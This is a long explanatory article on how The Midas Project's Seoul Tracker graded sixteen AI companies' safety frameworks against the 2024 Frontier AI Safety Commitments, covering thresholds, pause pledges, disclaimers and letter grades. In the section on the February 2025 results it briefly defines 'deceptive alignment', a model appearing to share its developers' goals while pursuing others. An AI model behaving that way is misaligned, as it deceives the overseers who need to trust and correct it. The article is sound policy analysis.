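# How The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker grades the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

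## The promises made in Seoul and the group that grades them

The Seoul Tracker is an online report card on AI companies. The Midas Project, a US watchdog nonprofit, launched it in February 2025 to check whether sixteen companies had kept a promise they made to the British and South Korean governments nine months earlier. Each company had agreed to publish a policy on how it would assess and limit severe risks from its most capable AI models. The Midas Project read what the companies had published and gave each a letter grade for how far it had fulfilled the promise.

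### The summit and the signatories

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the two-day AI Seoul Summit. The two countries co-hosted the summit, which was the second in a series of international meetings on AI that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that this was the first time so many leading AI companies from so many parts of the world had agreed to the same safety commitments.

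Nine of the sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute come from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. The signatories also differ in purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build the most capable models they can, while Samsung mainly sells electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute is a research centre that releases its language models for free.

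Four more companies joined three days before the deadline for meeting the commitments. On 7 February 2025 the British government added names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian coding company Magic, and two Chinese developers of language models, MiniMax and 01.ai. The Midas Project's report that month covered only the original sixteen companies.

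### What the companies promised

The commitments are grouped under three outcomes. Companies commit to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models; to make themselves accountable for doing so, with roles and resources inside the company; and to be suitably open about their approach with outsiders, including governments. Eight numbered paragraphs give the detail, including a pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep its risks below the limits it has set.

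The commitments apply only to "frontier AI". *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, defines this as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work and matches or surpasses the abilities of the best existing models. The threshold therefore rises whenever the best models improve. Under a strict reading, a company whose models trail the leaders may have no frontier model at all, and it is then unclear how much of the text binds it.

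The duty to publish is more specific. The signatories agreed to show how they had met the commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. The Midas Project treated the summit's opening day in Paris, 10 February 2025, as the deadline. Each framework was also supposed to show that the company was keeping its other commitments. The summit itself put little emphasis on safety. According to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, French officials had told researchers at a Washington think tank that safety would be one of five topics in Paris.

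The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no inspector, audit or penalty. Each company sets its own risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In an article on Nordot, Maria Koskinen, a policy manager at the AI governance vendor Saidot, contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, in which legislators define "systemic risk" and so give companies firmer guidance. The signatories may also change their approach later if they tell the public and give reasons.

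The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments in May 2024 but told the UK government that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, also welcomed them and expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. The governments had not appointed anyone to make that judgment on the public's behalf.

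### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the first framework followed that September. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. People in the field often call all of them "responsible scaling policies", or RSPs, and The Midas Project calls them "red line" policies.

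Many frameworks use if-then rules. The company picks a capability that would make a model dangerous, tests for it, and commits to certain precautions if the model has it. In the version METR reproduces, OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons is roughly that a model rates "High" in that category if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. The next level, "Critical", is for models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

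The rule has a threshold (the "High" rating) and mitigations (the safeguards), the two things most emphasized in the Seoul text. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself what "sufficiently" means. Graders have to account for words like this when they judge a framework's quality.

Three signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) already had frameworks when they went to Seoul, so the British government's announcement asked only companies that had not yet published one to do so. Most of the others had to start from nothing. By December 2025 there were twenty signatories, and METR counted twelve published frameworks among them.

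Frameworks have acquired some legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the same twelve, says one reason to look at them closely is that legislation uses them as a source and point of reference. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. But a company can also weaken a framework after publishing it, which a single check on the day of the deadline would miss. Reviewers for the July 2026 edition of the AI safety index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

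### The Midas Project

The Midas Project says it was founded in early 2024 and describes its work as a mix of research, outreach and public advocacy. It looks for good safety practice in the industry, monitors whether companies follow their own policies, and publishes "concise scorecards" and other analyses for regulators, investors and the public. When it finds a company backtracking, it tries to mobilise employees, customers and allied groups until the company changes course. The group is named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and others use the story to illustrate the danger of giving a powerful system a badly specified goal.

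The Midas Project's founder and executive director, Tyler Johnston, previously worked in animal advocacy, at The Humane League and the Good Food Institute, and he took the group's strategy from that field. In the forum post that introduced the group, Johnston described the risks of AI as partly a market failure, because competition pushes even cautious companies to cut corners and consumers who want the industry to slow down have no obvious way to express that in what they buy. He thought regulation was the most promising remedy but expected it to come too slowly. In the meantime, he wanted to copy the campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which activists threatened to expose food companies that fell short of their customers' expectations on animal welfare. Nearly every large American food company ended up pledging to go cage-free.

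Johnston added in a footnote that nobody yet knew how many of those pledges the food companies would honour. Any campaign that seeks promises has this problem, which is roughly the one the Seoul Tracker addresses.

The group's first target was Cognition, a start-up that makes an autonomous coding agent called Devin. The Midas Project called on it to publish a safety policy based on risk evaluations, the kind of document the Seoul signatories had just promised. One reader objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, and that the developers who trained those models posed the greater danger. Johnston broadly agreed, but answered that a small group had to begin with a company too small to ignore it. Cognition responded only by releasing an acceptable use policy, and Johnston conceded later that year that the campaign had not yet been strong enough. The Seoul commitments offered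 a better opening because the big developers had already made the promise in public and accepted a deadline, so a campaigner needed only to check whether they had kept it.

The Midas Project had very little money for this. In late 2024 Johnston told prospective donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, that the group had worked its first months on less than $25,000, with help from volunteers. He was the only full-time employee. The group then had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for roughly a year. Its largest institutional grant so far was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and most of the rest of its funding came from individuals. Johnston had heard that some institutions found adversarial work like this hard to fund because of the legal and reputational risk. The Midas Project states on its donation page that it accepts no direct contributions from companies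 in the industries it monitors, nor from their leaders.

The group does not depend on the companies it grades, but it is not neutral. When Johnston launched it, he was also a volunteer and board member for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. Readers of the launch post asked why the website did not show who was behind the project. Johnston replied that a nonprofit's public filings would disclose its funding and leadership, and that he wanted to protect contributors because the work could "make some powerful enemies".

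In June 2025, The Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a long compilation of concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI later subpoenaed Johnston at home. He recalled, in an interview that Landymore covered for Futurism, that the company wanted to know about every former employee the group had spoken to. These events came after the first grades, so they cannot have influenced them, but they do bear on any later revision of OpenAI's grade.

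### The launch of the tracker

The need for a grader was clear from the start. In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, published on the day of the announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) called the commitments more real than almost any other kind the companies could have made. But he complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks said or whether the companies followed them. Discussion usually went no further than noting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies did not. If people paid so little attention to three frameworks, the problem would be worse with sixteen, because a company could get credit for having a plan by publishing almost anything.

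Johnston was already doing this kind of reading. Around January 2025 he compared two versions of OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model and posted every difference. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that OpenAI had made the changes quietly and that the page still carried its December date.

He announced the tracker on the same forum, under the name tylerjohnston, on 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit. He asked readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written", and as implemented where there was evidence. He invited corrections and planned to update the page as companies released or changed their policies. Johnston saw little urgency or rigour in the policies, and thought they differed mostly in how vague they were. Supporters of voluntary frameworks had hoped instead that companies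 would compete to be the safest, or that their experiments would show regulators which rules worked. Johnston hoped the report card would at least show outsiders that some frameworks deserve more trust than others.

The press release followed on 19 February and was firmer in tone. The Midas Project (2025) said that most of the sixteen companies had failed to live up to every component of the promise, and that none had earned better than a B-. Jimmy Pham, the group's program manager, said governments and civil society had to ensure that companies were not "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" they did not keep. The group describes the tracker on its home page as an assessment of progress across "five key components".

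The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, repeated the tracker's tally of compliant companies in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It presented the tally as a finding and left out Johnston's caveat that it was an opinionated take.

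## Turning the commitments into criteria and finding the evidence

The Seoul text is short, and many of its sentences contain several promises. To grade companies, Johnston first had to separate those promises and work out which ones a reader could check in a published framework. Others concern what a company does in private, and for those a framework shows only what the company intends. The text also gives companies considerable discretion. In AGORA's copy, the words "as appropriate" occur four times in eight paragraphs, and in practice the company decides what is appropriate.

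### Risk assessment (paragraph I)

Paragraph I commits companies to assessing the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle". They must do this before deploying a model, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The same words qualify their duty to consider results from outside evaluators and governments. A grader can therefore check whether a framework promises tests before every release. If the framework doesn't mention tests during training, the grader has a weaker case for marking it down, because the company can reply that it did not think them appropriate. The assessments should also cover how well the company's mitigations work against foreseeable use and misuse.

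Graders need the safety reports, usually called system cards, that companies release with new models, because a framework can't prove that the tests took place. Small details in these reports can matter, as shown by the changes to OpenAI's o1 report that Johnston posted on LessWrong as tylerjohnston. In a passage added after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that outside red-teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) and its own Preparedness Framework tests had used a "near-final checkpoint", an earlier version of the model. OpenAI reasoned that the results still applied because the later changes were small improvements, such as better formatting. Most people would probably say that OpenAI assessed o1 before deploying it, but strictly it assessed that earlier version. Johnston thought the practical stakes were small but was still frustrated that OpenAI was already struggling to follow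 its own framework.

### Thresholds (paragraph II)

Paragraph II is the longest of the eight and the most important for a grader, since mitigations and pauses both depend on the thresholds it requires. It contains five separate demands, and the definitions at the end of the document add a sixth, that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. For each demand, a grader can ask whether a company met it and how well.

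| Demand | Yes/no question | Question of quality |
|---|---|---|
| State thresholds | Does the framework give at least one point at which a severe risk would be intolerable? | Do the thresholds cover the main severe risks, and are they low enough to matter? |
| Monitor how close a model is | Does the company promise to check this? | Are the checks frequent enough to catch a model before it crosses? |
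| Take outside input | Does the company say who outside it helped define the thresholds? | Did those people have any real influence? |
| Explain the choice | Does the framework give an explanation? | Does the explanation rest on evidence? |
| Give specific examples | Does the framework describe a situation that would be intolerable? | Would an outsider recognise that situation if it arose? |
| Make a breach assessable | Does the framework name a test or an observable ability? | Would two experts with the same results reach the same answer? |

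The wording is firmer for some demands than for others. Companies "will" set out thresholds and assess whether a model has breached them, but they "should" explain the thresholds, give examples and define them with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". A company could argue that only the "will" demands are binding. The paragraph also asks for thresholds that align with relevant international agreements but doesn't name any, which leaves a grader little to check.

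OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, for example, states a threshold (meaningful help to a novice), but it is less clear whether anyone could assess a breach. OpenAI could ask novices to attempt parts of the work with the model and compare them with novices who had only the tools of 2021. But the rule sets no minimum for the difference between the two groups, so careful graders might disagree about whether to give credit.

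A framework can also pass every yes/no question and still have thresholds in the wrong place. Johnston made this kind of complaint about Anthropic's framework a few months after he launched the tracker. Anthropic had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for models that could roughly replace an entry-level remote researcher. Johnston pointed out that this threshold required only the third of Anthropic's tiers of safeguards, not the fourth (ASL-4), plus a written safety case about misalignment. Anthropic had already put the third tier in place. He preferred a much lower threshold, at software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The October 2024 version of the policy had used that level as a "checkpoint" on the way to the third tier. Anthropic had stated a threshold and matched safeguards to it, as the Seoul text requires, but Johnston objected that the company would get no practice with its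 own rules until it suddenly had an endless supply of automated workers.

The last row of the table is awkward because it makes the quality of a threshold part of the commitment. If a threshold is too vague for anyone to tell when a model has crossed it, the company has not kept the commitment, however good the rest of its framework is.

### Mitigations, pauses and investment (paragraphs III to V)

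Paragraph III is easier to satisfy on paper. Companies must "articulate" how they will identify and implement mitigations, which mostly requires a clear description. A grader should look for safety measures, such as changes to a model's behaviour, and security measures to protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who had the weights could run the model without its safeguards. The paragraph calls for "robust" security controls but does not specify how robust, and outsiders can rarely inspect them.

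The relevant evidence may also be in another document. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that a separate compliance framework, written for California's SB 53 and other regulations, covers how it protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains its voluntary policy. A grader who read only that policy could mark Anthropic down for omitting something it had published elsewhere. The page is still the company's own account, so a grader should check its claims.

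Paragraph IV has the strongest wording in the document. A company must set out what it will do if a model's risk meets or exceeds a threshold, and may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If mitigations cannot achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A grader can check whether a company's framework includes this pledge, which person or committee can invoke it, and what exceptions apply. The pledge's weakness is that the company itself assesses the remaining risk.

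It is very hard to judge whether a company has kept a pledge to pause. If it has never paused, perhaps none of its models has crossed a threshold, or perhaps one has and the company carried on. Outsiders would need the test results to tell which. They can at least compare successive versions of the pledge to see whether the company has weakened it.

Paragraph V is probably the hardest of the eight to turn into a criterion. Companies agree to "continually invest" in their ability to do everything in the first four paragraphs, but the text sets no amount or baseline. A grader can check that a framework includes a schedule for reviewing whether mitigations still work. The companies also agree to contribute to emerging best practice and standards and to take them into account, but almost any company that attends an industry meeting could say it has done so.

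### Accountability and openness (paragraphs VI to VIII)

In paragraph VI, companies commit to adhere to the first five commitments and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to do so. The framework should show who is responsible and how often the company reviews its arrangements, but it will seldom show whether the resources are sufficient. Any failure of conduct under paragraphs I to V also breaches the duty to adhere in paragraph VI, so a grader has to decide whether to count it twice.

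Paragraph VII covers public transparency about the preceding commitments. A company may hold back information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The company itself makes that judgment. An outsider who finds a gap cannot tell whether the company withheld something for good reason or had nothing to report. Companies should still share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments, again "as appropriate", but a watchdog without access to those exchanges cannot give credit for them. In its press release, The Midas Project wrote of companies that failed to "publicly fulfill" the commitment, which suggests that it counted only what the public could see. That is fair for the framework itself, which the companies promised to publish, but less fair for the supporting detail,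 which the text allows them to share privately.

Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company can therefore comply by saying that it involves no outsiders, but not by using outside testers without mentioning them. The yes/no question of whether a company complies is easy to answer but gives almost no information about how much outside scrutiny there is.

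### When a company changes its approach

The clause that lets signatories revise their approaches requires them to announce each change and give reasons, and a grader can check both. The clause is less clear about how much a company may change. The preamble refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", so on a loose reading everything in those paragraphs is open to revision, including the pledge to pause, and only the three broad outcomes stay fixed. On a strict reading, the paragraphs are fixed too, and a company may revise only how it carries them out. The strict reading fits the rest of the document better, because paragraph VI calls the earlier paragraphs "commitments" and says companies will adhere to them.

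The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tests this clause. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" and says it will keep updating it, partly because the risks to society depend on what many developers do. The new version has a table matching capability thresholds to the mitigations Anthropic believes they require across the industry, along with the mitigations the company itself plans. Anthropic met the procedural half of the clause by telling the public about the changes and giving reasons. But a recommendation to the whole industry is not clearly a limit that Anthropic accepts for itself. A grader would have to return to paragraphs II and IV and ask what Anthropic still promises to do if its competitors do nothing. According to Axios, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index described the weakened pledges at Anthropic and three other companies as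 "moving the goalposts".

### The tracker's five components

The Midas Project's home page, the press release and Johnston's launch post do not name the tracker's five components. Without the definitions on the tracker's own page, a reader can only infer which components match which paragraphs.

The obvious guess is that the five components are paragraphs I to V, which make up all of Outcome 1. This would fit The Midas Project's description of the promise as one to implement "red line" risk evaluation policies, and the findings in the press release, which are mostly about thresholds and the kinds of risk that companies address. But it would also mean that a watchdog had left out accountability and transparency, which seems odd, and had given a full component to the vague promise of continued investment. The Midas Project may instead have combined all eight paragraphs into five components,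 for example by keeping the first three separate, joining IV and V, and putting the last three together under openness and accountability. Eight paragraphs can be divided into five groups in 35 ways without changing their order, so the number of components alone does not show which paragraphs each one covers.

The press release reports that ten of the sixteen companies failed to fulfil every component, which leaves six that fulfilled them all, and that risk thresholds were "vague and non-comprehensive" across all the companies. So a company could pass with vague thresholds. The Midas Project seems to have checked first whether each part of the promise was there and then, separately, how good it was. This is lenient, given that the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached.

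It is also uncertain whether the tracker covers the eight best practices in the preamble, which include red-teaming, safeguards against insider threats, rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and tools that let users tell whether audio or images are AI-generated. The companies affirm these practices in a separate sentence from the one about publishing a framework, so a grader of frameworks could reasonably leave them out. The ITU gave some of them more prominence in its summary of the commitments, listing red-team testing and the security of model weights before the frameworks.

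### What counts as evidence

The published framework is the main evidence, because publishing one is the part of the promise with a deadline. To judge implementation, a grader has system cards, companies' own accounts of their compliance, and press reports, which are much fuller for some companies than for others. A company that publishes long system cards gives a grader more chances to find a lapse, as OpenAI did with o1. Companies that publish nothing about their tests give no such chances, so unless the grader marks them down for silence, more candid companies will score worse for disclosing more.

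METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is a good cross-check on whether a framework exists. In the December 2025 copy, ten of the twelve published frameworks belong to the original sixteen signatories, and the other two are from Magic and Nvidia. METR found no framework from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.ai or MiniMax. It lists IBM and Samsung separately from both groups. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published an "on-device AI Safety Framework".

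Those two cases show that even deciding whether a framework exists takes some judgment. Samsung has a document with the right words in the title, but the Seoul promise was for a framework "focused on severe risks", and a grader has to read the document to see whether it qualifies. The list also doesn't show how good the frameworks are. METR says that including a document does not mean endorsing its substance, and when *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the same twelve against established risk management practice, the median score was only about 18%.

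### Drafts, latecomers and silence

xAI published an eight-page draft in February 2025, according to a TechCrunch report that 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes. The copy in the references of METR (2025), the March edition of its comparison of frameworks, has a file name dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline. METR cited it next to finished frameworks, which makes sense in a survey of what companies have written. A grader should be more careful, because a company can abandon a draft without breaking any promise. The best course is probably to grade what the draft contains, withhold full credit, and note any date the company sets for the final version. xAI set 10 May. It missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported from The Midas Project's findings. By December, METR listed xAI's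 framework among the published ones.

When a company publishes its framework late, the grader has to record both the missed deadline and the quality of the framework, which may still be good. A tracker that updates a single grade over time will tend to lose the record of the missed deadline. A separate column for the publication date would preserve it, and METR's list already has one.

Frameworks written before the commitments are less of a problem, because the Seoul text does not require a new document. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first wrote their frameworks before the eight paragraphs existed, so a grader cannot assume that the frameworks cover all of them. A framework from 2023 could set careful thresholds and leave out the role of outsiders because nobody had yet asked for it. The version to grade is the one in force at the deadline.

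A company that has published nothing has failed, whatever it does internally, because it promised to publish. Its only serious defence is that it has no frontier model. That defence would be more convincing if the company stated it publicly and explained what it would do if it built such a model. It could draw on the example framework METR has written for developers of "pre-frontier" AI.

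## Giving verdicts and letter grades

The tracker gives each company a verdict and a letter grade. The verdict states whether the company fulfilled, partly fulfilled or did not fulfill its promise. The letter grade is an overall mark that seems to depend heavily on how good the company's framework is, so a company can earn the best verdict and still get a mediocre grade.

### The results of February 2025

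The Midas Project gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic. Six companies got an F. The other nine fell in between, and the group referred readers to the tracker for their individual grades.

The group's statement that ten of the sixteen companies "failed to publicly fulfill every component" means that each of the ten missed at least one component, though it could be read as saying that they fulfilled none. In the ITU's count from the tracker, six companies met the commitments, four complied partially and six fell short, so the ten include the four that complied partially.

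The press release names only three of the ten (Meta, Mistral AI and xAI). A third-party wiki lists verdicts for all sixteen companies, and its totals match the press release and the ITU's count. The table compares the wiki's list with the frameworks METR had found by December 2025.

| Verdict | Companies, according to the wiki | On METR's list of published frameworks? |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | All six |
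| Partly fulfilled | Cohere, Meta, Naver, xAI | All four |
| Unfulfilled | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None |

The wiki is a second-hand source, but METR's list matches its group of companies with unfulfilled promises exactly. Those six companies are the six original signatories without a published framework, and presumably also the six that got an F. METR's list can't confirm which of the other companies fulfilled their promises and which did so only partly, because it records only that a framework exists.

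If six companies fulfilled every component and the best of them got a B-, the letter grade must measure more than compliance. Johnston also treated compliance and quality as separate when he wrote at the launch that both were much worse than he had hoped.

The Midas Project criticized all the companies' thresholds as vague and incomplete, and named OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies with the best verdict. But it credited many companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as the use of AI in biological weapons and cyberattacks. These companies also covered models that act autonomously and "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

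These remarks are too general to explain why one company got a higher grade than another. The group did not explain in the press release how much a vague threshold lowers a grade, or what a company would have to do for an A. Some of the vagueness was probably unavoidable at the time, because companies that wanted to write a precise threshold had no agreed standard to copy. METR's *Common Elements* (March 2025) reports that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

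The press release also gives no reasons for individual verdicts, so readers have to infer possible reasons by comparing the companies' documents with the Seoul text.

### Anthropic: fulfilled, with a B-

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy applied at the deadline. Anthropic's list of versions shows that it was in force from 15 October 2024 until the end of March 2025. The policy sorts safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the standard for Anthropic's models at the time, and ASL-3 was the next tier up.

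Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the existing thresholds for ASL-2 to remain appropriate, or if the model had crossed a threshold but Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. In the second case, Anthropic also had to test the model again to confirm that it did not need still stronger safeguards.

The fulfilled verdict makes sense because paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul text ask for thresholds, mitigations and a rule for what happens when a model crosses a threshold, and the policy has all three. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article on The Midas Project's findings, called the policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made.

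The B- is harder to explain, but the policy has at least one obvious gap. The follow-up test was supposed to confirm that a model didn't need ASL-4 safeguards, but Anthropic wrote that it was still working on the thresholds that would require them. A grader could disregard this gap in the verdict, because the Seoul text calls for thresholds without specifying how high they must go, but could reasonably lower the letter grade for it. The gap also fits the complaint that thresholds were "non-comprehensive", although The Midas Project did not cite it as a reason for the B-.

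Johnston's objection to the AI R&D-4 threshold shows how the group judges thresholds, though it can't have been the basis of the B-. He made it in July 2025, five months after the grade, when version 2.2 of the policy was in force. He wanted to know how soon a real model would cross the threshold and what Anthropic would then have to do differently. A company can define a threshold clearly and still do badly on both questions.

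### Meta: partly fulfilled

Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February, a week before the deadline, and presented it as a response to the Seoul commitments. The framework starts from six catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons, and describes "threat scenarios" that could lead to each. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help and steals the company's most valuable secrets, for much less than criminals would charge.

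Meta then gives each model one of three ratings:

- **Critical:** the model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Meta stops development.
- **High:** the model gives significant help towards a scenario but does not enable it. Meta does not release the model and works to bring the risk down.
- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help. Meta can release it.

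This satisfies much of the Seoul text. Meta sets thresholds, explains why it chose them, gives specific examples and promises to stop if it has to. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, described the commitment as very high-level, like OpenAI's. The tracker seems to have judged OpenAI's promise fulfilled, so lack of detail alone probably can't explain Meta's lower verdict.

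The press release doesn't make clear which component Meta missed, but there are several candidates. The most likely is probably accountability, if the tracker has a component for it. Meta refers to "a leadership team" that approves releases and "senior-level decision-makers" who sign off on risk ratings, without identifying their posts or resources. It often mentions outside experts, but usually with a qualification such as "where appropriate".

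Another candidate is whether anyone could tell that a model had crossed a threshold. Meta admits in its footnotes that it relies on expert deliberation rather than a fixed set of numbers, because the science of testing models is not good enough yet. That may well be true, but an outsider with the same test results couldn't work out which rating Meta ought to give.

Meta's definitions also make the thresholds higher than they first appear. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that model. If a competitor already sells a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model arguably cannot reach the Critical level. For the High rating, Meta would measure how much a model helps by comparing people who use it with people who have only existing resources, which include existing AI models. That baseline rises with every release, so a series of models could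 each add a little danger without any one of them adding a "significant" amount. OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, in the version METR reproduced later that year, avoids this by comparing a model with the tools of 2021.

Meta's framework covers fewer risks than the frameworks the tracker praised. None of its six outcomes involves a model that acts against its developers' wishes, and the framework mentions deception only as something that might make test results unreliable. Meta kept the list short to avoid spreading its efforts across "theoretical risks". It included only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The Seoul text does not list the severe risks a company must cover, so Meta can argue that its short list complies. The list's narrowness would more naturally affect the letter grade than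 the verdict.

The procedure for a Critical model has another weakness. Meta would pause development and investigate whether another barrier still prevented the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add that barrier to the framework as a new threat scenario, and the model could then drop to High. This makes some sense, because a model that helps with one essential step may still fail at the next. But Meta would be rewriting its thresholds just after an expensive model had crossed one, when it had the most to gain from a lower rating.

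### Mistral AI: unfulfilled

Mistral AI published no framework, so there was nothing to compare with the Seoul text. In such cases, the letter grade adds nothing to the verdict. The missing framework was awkward because Mistral was the only French signatory and France hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

Gallagher says that xAI's draft of February 2025 "largely consisted of placeholders", but the wiki puts xAI in the middle group with Meta. If that is right, a company could avoid the lowest verdict by publishing an unfinished document. This is partly reasonable, because the companies promised to publish and a draft gives outsiders something to criticise. But the middle verdict then covers both xAI's placeholders and a full framework like Meta's, and only the letter grade can distinguish them.

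The cases of IBM and Samsung are less clear than Mistral's because each company published a document, though METR doesn't date either one. The Midas Project may have read the documents and decided that they didn't meet the promise, or the documents may have appeared after the first grades. Zhipu.ai's case is closer to Mistral's, since *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found no framework from any Chinese signatory. The paper adds that the failure was not specific to China.

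### Whether an escape clause breaks the promise

Google published a new version of its framework a day after Meta's. Johnston noticed that both companies included disclaimers, and he asked whether policies like these fulfilled a commitment.

In its disclaimer, Meta promises to protect models rated Critical against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston thought "commercially practicable" left the promise without force, because a company will always protect its models when that is in its own interest. Google's disclaimer is broader. Google describes certain mitigations as recommendations for the whole industry, and warns that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Johnston still saw some value in companies stating their intentions publicly, since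 this might help turn the standards into law later, but he wanted companies to label them as intentions.

Oddly, Meta makes an exception for cost only in its promise to secure the models that would do the most harm if someone stole them. Its promise for models rated High has no such exception.

Google DeepMind (2025) justified Google's condition in the blog post that accompanied the framework by calling security a "collective-action problem", in which one developer's precautions lose much of their value to society if others don't take them too. This is a fair point about theft, because strong security at Google does little for the public if a thief can take an equally capable model from a careless competitor. The argument is weaker when Google is ahead, because no competitor then has an equally capable model to steal. It is also weaker for dangers that come from Google's own decision to release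 a model.

The best reply to Johnston is that the Seoul text gives companies this latitude. It sets no fixed level of security, and it lets them change their approach if they tell the public why. Google and Meta were arguably more honest than a company that makes an unconditional promise and later withdraws it, because they announced their conditions in advance.

The reply has limits, though. In the copy of the text that Stein-Perlman posted, the clause on changes begins "Given the evolving state of the science in this area", which suggests that companies may revise their approach when they learn something new. A competitor's behaviour and the cost of security are different sorts of reasons, and the pledge not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high has no exception for either. Meta's disclaimer is easier to defend on this point, because Meta still promises to stop developing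 a Critical model and hedges only on how well it will secure that model. Google's disclaimer could in principle apply to any protocol in the framework, including those on deployment.

If the wiki is right, the tracker judged that Google fulfilled its promise and Meta fulfilled only part of it. The tracker therefore does not seem to have treated a disclaimer as enough to deny a company the best verdict, although the disclaimer may have lowered Google's letter grade. Google later softened the passage. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the passage describes the mitigations as "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole" and no longer warns that Google's own adoption may depend on others.

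### What the ITU took from the tracker

When the ITU cited the tracker in its 2025 report, it included the verdicts but left out the letter grades. It wrote that only six firms had "fully met the commitments" and that this showed uneven engagement by companies. It did not mention that the best of the six got a B-, or that The Midas Project considered the thresholds vague at all six, so Microsoft's verdict looks like full marks to the report's readers.

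The ITU also described the failures more gently. The Midas Project's headline was that companies "fell short", and it counted ten that had missed some part of the promise. The ITU used "fell short" for only the bottom six and called the other four "partially compliant". Both descriptions are accurate, but readers would conclude from the press release that most companies had failed, and could conclude from the ITU's report that most had at least partly succeeded.

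The phrase "fully met the commitments" is also too generous, because the ITU counts red-team testing and security for model weights among those commitments. A published framework can show that a company plans to do these things, but the verdicts on the six companies are weak evidence that any of them had done so.

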